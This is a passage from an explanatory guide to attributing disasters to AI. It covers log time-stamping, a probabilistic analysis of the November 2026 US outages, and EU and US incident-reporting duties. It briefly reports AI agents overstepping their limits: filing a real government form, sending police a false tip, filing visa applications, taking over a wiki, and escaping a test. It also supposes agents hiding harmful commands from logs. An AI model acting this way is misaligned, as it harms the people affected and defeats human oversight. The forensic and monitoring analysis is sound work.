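An official's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Edwards and colleagues point out that countries have an incentive to exaggerate how well they can trace attacks, because doing so may deter other attackers.

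### AI as a scapegoat

A person or company can blame an AI without having arranged anything. For example, a company whose network fails through its own neglect can usually find a recent AI release to blame. The calculation treats the timing of such a failure as accidental, because the company only picked out a coincidence that already existed.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) warn that institutions may escape scrutiny by saying that an algorithm made the decision. Their main example is a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that allegedly denied care that doctors had approved. The plaintiffs say the company kept using the tool although it knew that 90% of the tool's denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. UnitedHealth is playing down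 the AI's role, so an analyst cannot assume that companies always exaggerate it.

Killoran and Park think investigators should not dismiss public blame of AI as scapegoating. They divide it into three kinds, each of which suggests a different failure. People who say they do not understand a system may be pointing to a lack of transparency. Complaints that staff could not overrule the system suggest that it had too much authority, and moral outrage suggests that it broke a shared norm. Their article is an opinion piece and does not test this classification. Complaints about overruling the system are probably the most useful for an investigation into causes, because records can show whether staff had a way to intervene and whether they tried.

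The strength of an accusation as evidence depends on how likely the accuser would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a hospital would publicly blame its AI for 80% of the failures the AI caused and 50% of those its own staff caused. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. An admission by the AI's developer is much stronger evidence. If the developer would admit responsibility in 30% of cases when its AI was the cause and 1% when it was not, the ratio is 30. A denial would have a ratio of 70/99, or about 0.7, which is only weak evidence that the AI was not the cause.

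### Records that are hard to forge

Edwards and colleagues give "Evidence can be spoofed" as one reason for caution about attribution, since people can copy, alter, create or delete digital records and disguise attacks as accidents. How hard this is depends on who keeps the records, so the best defence against arranged evidence is a record that the suspect could not have written or changed.

| Record | What a forger would need | What it may miss |
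|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | Permission to write to the log | Actions outside the logged tools |
| Records of an unconnected company, such as a network provider | Access to that company's systems, or help from its staff | Anything that did not pass through those systems |
| Physical measurements from several places | Control of many separate instruments | The command that led to the event |
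| A log with trusted time-stamps | A way to falsify entries before they are stamped | Anything missing from the log when it was stamped |

Physical measurements are especially useful for establishing when the disaster happened. Earthquake sensors in several towns can record an explosion, and instruments across a power grid can record the moment a generator fails. Changing the clock at the damaged site would not alter the other readings, so they can reveal a false time. They can't show whether someone chose the time of the explosion to create a coincidence, because the readings would be genuine either way.

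Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) sets out a method for protecting digital records with trusted time-stamps. The owner of a file calculates its *hash*, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and sends the hash to a time-stamping service. The service adds the time and signs the result without needing to see the file, so a company can stamp confidential logs.

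A dishonest service could still sign a false date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta proposed that each certificate include information from the one before it. The service could then insert a back-dated certificate only by changing later ones that its customers already hold. Their other proposal has no central service. The hash determines which of many users must sign the time-stamp, so a forger cannot choose willing accomplices.

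A time-stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but its owner could have written it much earlier. To show that the file is no older than a given day, the owner must also include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. A company could stamp each minute's entries in an agent's log as they arrive, linking each stamp to the one before. Adding or removing a harmful command later would then break the chain.

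An intact log may still be incomplete. Stamping protects whatever the logging program recorded, including false entries, and an agent may have acted through a tool that the program did not monitor. If a careful agent could keep 60% of its harmful commands out of the log, finding none there has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, compared with 0.05 for a complete log, so it does little to clear the agent. An investigator can look for gaps by comparing the log with an outside record. If the network provider counted 5,000 requests from the agent's machine and the log contains 4,940, the other 60 need an explanation.

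## The American outages of November 2026, worked through

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, at least eight large American organisations had computer failures that disrupted work, travel or payments, and many people suspected AI. By early December, Microsoft and the FAA had explained the two largest failures in some detail. The case therefore shows how strongly the timing alone suggested that AI was involved, and how much that judgement changed once the causes were known.

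### Six days of failures

The table draws on Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a list by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, and on later reports.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide, for almost 24 hours | A software defect from July, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
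| 13 November | FAA | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional centres | A bad router installation that flooded the network |
| 13–14 November | Workday | Payroll and staff-management software | Services at a backup site that wrote to live databases |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and account access | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications, including final aircraft weights | A "technology issue", with no details |
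| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network | A software patch |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customer sign-in | None published |

No clear rule determines which outages belong on the list. Hochstein also includes an outage at Anthropic on 13 November. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) adds the National Weather Service, whose website failed for about an hour on 17 November during network maintenance.

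The two largest failures did not overlap. Microsoft's outage lasted from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on 12 November until 11:10 a.m. the next day, according to company records, which IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* gives in UTC. The FAA's trouble began more than four hours after Microsoft's outage ended, at around 3:30 p.m., according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. American reports to Downdetector climbed only from about 12:30 p.m. on the first day, according to Kehoe (2026) in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, so dating Microsoft's outage by complaints would have put its start over an hour too late.

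### What officials claimed

Republican senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were all a coincidence, it was "like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*.

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News on 16 November that AI was probably responsible for the outages. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was repeating a claim from an unnamed person in the technology industry that programs able to write and repair their own code had overrun systems not designed for such speed. Mullin did not name any program or affected system. He also said that the incidents were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack.

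Other officials denied any link. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", as IBTimes UK reported. The FAA had not yet identified the defective equipment, so his statement was weaker evidence than the same words would have been in December. Townhall's *Fox News' Laura Ingraham Couldn't Believe We Have No Cybersecurity Czar Right* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying there was no reason to believe any incidents were related.

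Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, instead argued that AI tools were finding security flaws so quickly that engineers had to install many fixes at once, on systems that could not cope with so many changes. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also blamed patching. But when a congressman asked him on 18 November whether five outages in a week were a coincidence, he replied that his gut feeling was that they were, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*.

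These positions conflict less than they appear to, because "related" can mean either that one attacker or faulty component directly caused several outages, or that a shared pressure, such as a rush to install security fixes, made many separate failures more likely. Rubio could consistently deny the first and still tell reporters, as he did the same week, that patching caused "short-term disruption". An analyst has to test the two separately, since only the second allows each outage to have its own technical cause.

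### Why the counts disagree

T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called pure coincidence across so many critical systems "statistically improbable" (Los Angeles Times, *‘It’s not fine’*, 2026). Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, told Gioino that the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence" (*‘The whole internet screams at once’*, 2026). Whether the week was improbable depends on what one counts.

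| Measure | Usual level | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large outages: over 50,000 US Downdetector reports about one company in a day | Slightly more than one a week | Four in the week to 17 November |
| US services that Downdetector flagged | 16 a day | 67 on 17 November |
| All US reports to Downdetector | About 1.6 million a week | 6.4 million in the week to 17 November |

At 1.1 large outages a week, the Poisson formula gives a 2.6% chance of four or more in a given week, so such weeks should occur about 1.3 times a year. But people noticed this cluster because of the outages, and would have noticed it whichever day it began. If the seven days can start at any time, a stretch with four or more large outages should occur roughly three times a year.

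Even that figure may be too low. Gioino reports that two other weeks in the past year, Christmas week and one in June, had more than four large outages. At a constant rate, we would expect about 0.3 such weeks a year, and the chance of two or more would be about 3%. This suggests overdispersion, although two weeks is a small sample. Christmas week has a seasonal explanation, because many people use games and new devices then. Kehoe mentions a long failure of the games service Steam on Christmas Eve.

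Over a longer period, the number of large outages was ordinary. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Downdetector counted three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, compared with a typical five. Apple's outage the next day brought the total to four. If "major" and "large" mean the same thing here, the timing was more unusual than the number, because all four came within six days and none in the 25 days before. Four outages scattered randomly over those 31 days would all fall within seven days of one another about 4% of the time.

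The jump from 16 flagged services to 67 reflects how widely people noticed trouble, but the number of separate causes was probably much smaller than 67. If services failed independently, a day with 67 would practically never happen, but one fault can cause Downdetector to flag many of them. Apple's faulty update alone affected Apple Pay, iCloud, the App Store and Apple Support. People also complain about the wrong service. During Microsoft's outage, reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own email provider.

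Most of the reports also came from a single failure. Microsoft's outage accounted for nearly 3.9 million of the 6.4 million, and without it the week would have had about 1.6 times the usual number instead of four times.

Hochstein's list of nine incidents, including Anthropic's, has no fixed threshold for inclusion. To judge whether nine is high, someone would have to compile the same kind of list for ordinary weeks, when journalists might not report a hotel chain's sign-in problem.

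*Plan for more disruption, not less* (Nield, 2026) contains the most alarming comparison, Rohit Krishnan's finding that this was the worst run of outages since August 2013. Downdetector's count of large outages could not produce that ranking, because over 13 years chance alone should give about 17 weeks with four or more large outages. A measure that gives more weight to important systems could produce it. Downdetector's count treats a worldwide email failure and a payment app that just passes 50,000 complaints as one outage each, though most people would give the email failure far more weight. Some week has to be the worst in any 13 years, and the ranking does not show how much worse this one was than the others.

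Other trackers differ even on the trend. Giles said that outages in Downdetector's American and British data had fallen since about 2022. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker of four cloud companies that lists 62 major outages since January 2020, 18 of them between January and 10 November 2026. That is a pace of 21 a year, up from about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. Both could be right, since the tracker covers only four companies and Downdetector depends on what the public notices. A tracker with a low enough threshold will also show many outages in any week. ThousandEyes recorded 417 network outages in the United States in one week of July, according to Network World's *2026 network outage report and internet health check* (2026).

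Multiplying the rates of the two most striking events helps explain Hawley's reaction. Suppose an outage as large as Microsoft's happens once a year. The United States had two other nationwide ground stops in the past 25 years, so the chance of both kinds of event in a particular week is about 1 in 34,000, or once in about 650 years. But nobody had chosen that pair beforehand. When a ground stop occurs, there is about a 67% chance that at least one large outage happened in the previous seven days, and many of those outages would have seemed just as suspicious.

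The newsletter econjared used the law of truly large numbers to argue that the outages were probably a coincidence. It then mistakenly equated the probability of a rogue actor with one minus the probability that chance would produce such a cluster somewhere. At 1.1 large outages a week, a year has about a 74% chance of containing at least one calendar week with four or more. The other 26% is the probability of a year without such a week, not the probability that someone caused this cluster.

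### The cluster of 8 July 2015

Americans had seen a similar coincidence 11 years earlier. On 8 July 2015, United Airlines grounded its flights after a router failed, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading for more than three and a half hours, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. The night before, someone using a Twitter account associated with the hacking group Anonymous had wondered whether the next day would be bad for Wall Street. The exchange traced its failure to a software update, and officials found no sign of an attack.

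The three failures may not have been separate events, because readers looking for news of the trading halt could have overloaded the newspaper's website. That would leave two independent failures. At the rate Downdetector currently records large outages, two or more should begin on the same day about four times a year.

The causes of the 2015 failures resemble those of November 2026, when a router halted flights and an update disrupted Apple's services. In 2015, no AI agents could have caused the failures and language models were not finding large numbers of software flaws, so a cluster like this can occur without either. But one example cannot show how often such clusters occur, particularly when people choose it because it resembles the case they want to explain.

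### AI events before the outages

All six days from 12 to 17 November fall within seven days of a release in the 2026 calendar. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out on the day Microsoft's services failed, Qwen4-Max on the day of the bank and airline failures, and two versions of GPT-6.2 on the day of the NSA and Apple failures.

This match is very weak evidence of a link. From 1 October to 18 November, 32 of 49 days (65%) fall within seven days of a release, so the likelihood ratio for one outage is at most about 1.5. The eight outages came in a single bunch and all match the same few releases, so multiplying their ratios together, which would give about 30, overstates the evidence. Of the 44 six-day stretches in the period, 12 fall entirely within these seven-day windows, so the ratio for the whole cluster is at most 3.7. It is probably lower, because the release calendar is incomplete.

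Reports of odd behaviour by AI systems were also common. Rebel News' *Rubio says there is no evidence a week of outages at Microsoft* lists several from October. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had repeatedly submitted a real government form during testing, and that another had sent police a false tip about a murder. The State Department said an AI agent had filed 20 visa applications. None of these incidents involved the systems that failed in November, so they are stronger evidence that AI systems sometimes misbehave than that an AI caused any particular outage.

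Each hypothesis also needs its own exposure date.

| Hypothesis | Exposure date | Value of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acted on its own | When an agent gained access to the system that failed | Unknown, since nobody has reported such access |
| A person used AI to attack | August or earlier | Almost none, because the window covers the whole autumn |
| An AI component malfunctioned | Days before 13 November, at the FAA | A ratio of up to about 13, for the ground stop only |
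| AI-written code failed | When the code went into service | Almost none if the fault can stay hidden for months |
| People's reaction to AI caused failures | 21 October, when US agencies urged immediate patching | A ratio of up to about 3 |

The August date comes from an FBI warning that criminals had been using ARTEX, an AI tool, to automate break-ins since at least that month. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) describes the warning and reports that the FAA had installed AI tools days before the ground stop. The figure of 13 assumes that the FAA installs such tools four times a year, so seven-day windows cover about 8% of days. The figure of 3 assumes one equally urgent call for patching per quarter and a four-week window.

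The FAA's AI tools were the most suspicious match in the series, because the agency that failed was using them. Their vendor, Air Space Intelligence, denied on the day of the ground stop that its technology had caused the stop, but a denial that early is weak evidence.

The outages caused some apparent AI anomalies. OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded errors in the connectors between their chatbots and Microsoft 365 because Microsoft's systems had failed.

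### How the causes outweighed the timing

Suppose that, before considering the dates, an analyst thought there was a 1% chance that the FAA's new AI tools caused the ground stop. A likelihood ratio of 13 would raise that to about 12%, which is high enough to justify examining the tools closely.

The investigation then found an explanation that did not involve them. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician had tried to install the new router on 21 October and failed. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. "He ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation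 led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The router then flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds through a backup copper line, and the older equipment became unstable.

The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed about three weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. This supports the account above, because blocking two remote sites should not have helped if the AI tools had caused the outage.

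Suppose investigators would find an explanation this complete in 60% of ground stops that the AI tools did not cause, but in only 0.5% of those that the tools did cause. The likelihood ratio for the AI explanation is then 1/120, and its probability falls from 12% to about 0.1%. That is lower than the 1% the analyst started with, because the engineering evidence against the AI explanation is much stronger than the timing evidence for it.

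The parties still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says the device worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked for a change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy requested an independent investigation and accused L3Harris of withholding network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to see the logs since 14 November, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Every account starts with the same router, so settling the dispute is unlikely to make an AI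 cause more probable.

Officials also stressed that technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble. By the 3/n rule, that record does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 4%. L3Harris is expected to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce three or four such failures.

Microsoft's explanation makes the release dates even less relevant. A July fix for the gateway servers that route traffic to Microsoft 365 introduced the defect, which caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Load tests had missed it because they used different traffic and less powerful machines. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline. When American traffic peaked, the defect made servers stop responding.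 Their work moved to the remaining servers, and in less than two hours over 80% of the servers had failed.

The extra traffic had a lag of 15 hours and the defect a lag of months, and both appear to have been necessary. The missing capacity was harmless on its own but helped trigger the failure.

Microsoft's final report ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft has an interest in clearing AI, since it sells AI products and Copilot was among the affected services, so its denial alone would be weak evidence. The denial carries more weight because the company also described a mechanism that reflects badly on its own testing, and service returned as engineers reversed the July change and restarted the servers. Ookla's independent measurements showed no change in response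 times on the wider internet during the worst of the outage, which is evidence against a wider network failure.

The two explanations have nothing technical in common, since one involves software on Microsoft's servers and the other involves a router on a separate government network. To cause both outages, a single agent or attacker would have had to plant a defect in July and arrange a bad installation in Arkansas in November. A shared pressure could still have made the separate failures more likely.

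### Hurried patching, outage by outage

Warner's explanation starts from a real emergency. On 21 October, US agencies told organisations to patch two flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The FBI advised anyone who could not patch immediately to take their website offline, and governments worked through the night, according to The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026). Other flaws kept appearing, and security workers called the month "Black October".

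The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) cites the security company Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at another security company, said that emergency patches change components that everything else depends on, often without full testing. This gives the hypothesis a plausible mechanism, but the mechanism still has to fit each outage.

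| Outage | Evidence | Was hurried patching the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The defect came from a fix deployed in July | Very unlikely |
| FAA | A technician was replacing a router | Very unlikely |
| Workday | A backup site wrote to live databases | Unlikely |
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank reported a software bug | Unknown |
| United Airlines | No detailed cause published | Unknown |
| NSA | Officials and unnamed sources blame a PHP patch | Probably |
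| Apple | The company blamed an internal update | Unknown |
| Marriott | No cause published | Unknown |

The NSA outage is the only clear match. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several sources linked the failure to urgent PHP patching, and that Clayton said the same publicly. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true if staff installed the patch during planned maintenance.

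Clayton's dates were less reliable. On 17 November he said the PHP update was "about 10 days ago", but the agencies had issued their warnings 27 days earlier. The shorter lag makes the connection look closer. He may have been thinking of a later patch. If so, the NSA's exposure date is the day its staff began installing that patch.

Warner did not extend his explanation to the FAA, whose failure he told WTVR came from physical work on its fibre lines. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) reports that he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, so he may know more about those three cases than the public does. However, a company might rather blame a race against hackers than its own carelessness, and Warner was promoting a bill on disclosing AI risks. His account does not replace details from JPMorgan Chase and Apple, but it is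 a good reason to ask for them.

News reports sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. Walker wrote on 17 November that in most cases the outages "have been attributed to software patching", but the same article gives specific causes for the outages at Chase, United, the FAA and Microsoft, and none of them is a security patch. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only the NSA outage had been publicly tied to AI.

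Apple's vague statement about an "update" adds little evidence that a hurried security patch caused its failure. Companies install updates for many reasons, such as adding features, and Apple did not say what this one was for. Suppose hurried security patches caused 10% of major failures that month. If every company with such a failure would blame an "update", and 40% of companies with other kinds of failure would too, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, and the probability that a hurried patch caused Apple's failure rises from 10% to 22%.

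The quiet weeks before the cluster are evidence against patching as a general explanation. If the rush to patch, which began on 21 October, was causing outages generally, large ones should have become more common soon afterwards. The usual rate would produce about 4.4 in the 28 days from 21 October to 17 November. Downdetector seems to have counted four, all at the end. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the usual rate to 2.3 times it, so patching might still have doubled it. Downdetector would also miss most failures inside government offices, including the NSA's, because the public does not see them. But there is no sign of a general rise in large outages that would need Warner's explanation.

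Warner also predicted more outages as companies continued patching. On 22 November a failure at Delta Air Lines delayed more than 2,000 flights, according to *Who's minding the tolling bells?* in The New Indian Express. Warner's prediction was easy to meet, since at the usual rate there is a 67% chance of at least one large outage in any week.

Staff cuts are another possible shared cause. The Straits Times noted that the FAA, United and Microsoft had all reduced their workforces or offered buyouts, but found no evidence that this caused the failures. If losing experienced engineers makes every kind of change riskier, it could contribute to both patching failures and bad router installations. The public reports do not allow anyone to separate the two effects.

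Even the NSA outage might have happened without AI. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said that the flaws had been known since at least 2024 and blamed its own decision-making and lack of resources for the delay in fixing them. Fixing them earlier might have avoided the rush, and a human researcher could have caused the same rush by publicising the flaws. Still, without AI the emergency probably would not have happened when it did. For JPMorgan Chase, United, Apple and Marriott, the first question is whether engineers were installing security fixes when the systems failed, which the companies' work orders should show.

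## What to report and do at a given probability

A 12% chance that the FAA's new AI tools caused the ground stop, as in the example above, would justify inspecting the tools but not accusing their vendor. The probability depends only on the evidence, but the right action also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The action threshold

A precaution is worth taking when

probability × loss avoided > cost

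or, equivalently, when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss avoided. Suppose that pausing an agent costs 1 unit (a unit might be a million dollars) and would avert a loss of 200 if the agent is the cause. The threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, 49 out of 50 such pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. The 50 pauses would cost 50 units, but the one necessary pause would save 200.

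The loss avoided includes only future harm, since a pause cannot undo the first failure. If an agent that caused the first failure had only a one in four chance of causing another such loss before the investigation ended, the expected loss avoided would fall to 50 units and the threshold would rise to 2%. Some pauses are also dangerous. If the agent dispatches ambulances and pausing it would cause a loss of 20 units, the threshold for averting a loss of 200 units is 10%.

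Public blame needs a different calculation, because most of the harm it does occurs only if the accusation is false. Suppose that correctly naming an agent does 10 units of good, because other users would check their own copies, and that wrongly naming it does 40 units of harm. Naming it is worthwhile if probability × 10 exceeds (1 − probability) × 40, so the probability that the agent was responsible must be above 80%. A private warning to other users would bring most of the benefit and do much less harm.

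| Step | Cost | Benefit if the AI is the cause | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs | 0.01 | 20 | 0.05% |
| Pause one system | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Privately warn other users | 0.4 | 8 | 5% |
| Publicly name the AI | 40 if wrong | 10 | 80% |

These figures are only illustrative, and each organisation needs its own. It should choose them before a disaster, when nobody is demanding a culprit.

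### Preserving evidence first

An analyst should copy the logs before estimating a probability. If a system overwrites its logs after three days and the estimate takes four, the evidence will be lost. The logs are also useful if the AI did not cause the disaster, because they can rule it out and direct investigators towards the real cause. The true threshold for copying them is therefore even lower than the one in the table.

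In the first hour, someone should switch off automatic deletion and copy the records of both the agent and the failed system to storage that the agent cannot change. The same person should note the clock errors, record the exact model version and settings, and ask outside suppliers to keep their own records. The copies may contain patients' or customers' data, so few people should have access to them.

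If the agent may still be doing harm, engineers should cut its connections immediately while a colleague copies the evidence. Disconnecting an agent usually destroys less evidence than shutting down its machine, because a shutdown erases the working memory. Reinstalling the software or updating the agent can wait until the copies are complete.

European law has a similar rule. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause (European Commission, *Article 73*).

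### Reporting duties in Europe

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link with its system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

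The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient. An indirect link can still require strong evidence. If an AI gives a doctor a wrong analysis and the doctor then harms a patient, the link is indirect even if the records prove it.

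It is less clear whether Article 73 already has any practical effect. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An amendment in July postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so on a literal reading the duty to report applies before the rules that determine who has it. Providers will probably not face routine enforcement before the later dates.

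Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the amendment did not postpone this duty. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

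A voluntary code of practice sets more detailed deadlines for these developers. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. For infrastructure and deaths, reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Developers then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

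The code also makes it less risky to file a report on weak evidence, because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, discusses a report about a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so he doubts that the incident met the legal definition of "serious". He also notes that the code requires developers to take account of near misses, which the Act does not mention. Records of near misses would help later analysts set prior odds.

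Some incidents may fall outside these rules. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and lawmakers were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and where these had affected the EU.

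### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, as published on Counsel Stack, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reporting section sets no probability threshold, but "discovering" an incident seems to require more than suspecting one.

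Employees can act on less evidence, because SB 53 protects those who have "reasonable cause to believe" they are reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a catastrophic risk must involve fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

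New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* gives the Act's reporting deadline as 72 hours. Developers should check the statute for what starts the 72 hours.

| Rule | Evidence required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; suspicion after a death | 2, 10 or 15 days |
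| EU code of practice | A causal link; reasonable suspicion for infrastructure and deaths | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

Engineers often need longer than any of these deadlines to find a cause, as they did after the 2003 blackout, so a developer that waits for certainty will often miss the deadline.

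### Can timing alone meet these thresholds?

None of these rules defines "reasonable likelihood" or "suspicion" numerically. The next table assumes, for illustration, that a regulator reads "reasonable likelihood" as 10%. It shows how probable an AI cause must be before considering the timing for the timing to raise that probability to each threshold. The table uses the highest possible likelihood ratios, so the starting probabilities actually needed are higher than those shown.

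| Timing evidence | Highest ratio | To pause (0.5%) | To report (10%) | To name the AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within seven days of any release in 2026 | 1.4 | 0.36% | 7.4% | 74% |
| Within seven days of GPT-6 Astra's release, with Astra named in advance | 8.3 | 0.06% | 1.3% | 33% |
| Within two seconds of one of an agent's 50 daily commands | 860 | 0.0006% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The first row shows that a coincidence with some release hardly affects any of these decisions. If a developer would not have reported an incident before checking release dates, the coincidence will rarely give it reason to do so. Such a coincidence shouldn't meet even the low standard of suspicion used after a death, because 69% of all fatal accidents would then meet it. A match to the second in reliable logs can justify a report even if the prior probability was very low.

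### How to word a finding

A finding should state the exact hypothesis, the range of prior probabilities, the window, the likelihood ratio and what would change the estimate. The conclusion should use an established scale of terms so that readers don't interpret "likely" in different ways. American intelligence analysts use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015).

| Term | Probability |
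|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A report should give the number beside the term. Many people would take "unlikely" to mean that they can ignore the AI, but on this scale it can mean 40%, which is 80 times the threshold for the pause. The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, which is where many estimates based on release dates fall.

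Suppose a hospital's network fails on the day the hospital connects a scheduling agent. It connects a new agent about once a month, so the likelihood ratio is about 19, as in the earlier example with a one-day window. The hospital could publish this statement:

> The hospital is investigating whether the scheduling agent it connected on 3 March caused that evening's network failure, meaning that the network would not have failed without the agent. Based on the agent's permissions, the hospital put the probability at 0.5% to 3% before considering the timing. A failure on the day of connection is about 19 times as probable if the agent was the cause as if it was not. An engineer who did not know the dates chose the one-day window. The agent is therefore unlikely or very unlikely to have caused the failure (a probability of 9% to 37%). A log showing that the agent sent a command to the failed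 equipment seconds before the failure would raise this estimate sharply, while proof that the fault began before the connection would rule the agent out.

If the hospital has paused the agent, it should explain that a small probability was enough to justify the pause, or people will assume the hospital has found the agent at fault.

Directive 203 also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis is true, and confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. A sentence such as "We have low confidence that the agent was unlikely to be the cause" would leave most readers unsure whether the evidence implicates the agent.

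"We cannot rule out AI" is true whether the probability is 40% or 0.01%, so readers learn almost nothing from it. "There is no evidence of AI involvement" is also ambiguous unless the speaker explains what investigators have checked.

### False blame, missed causes and corrections

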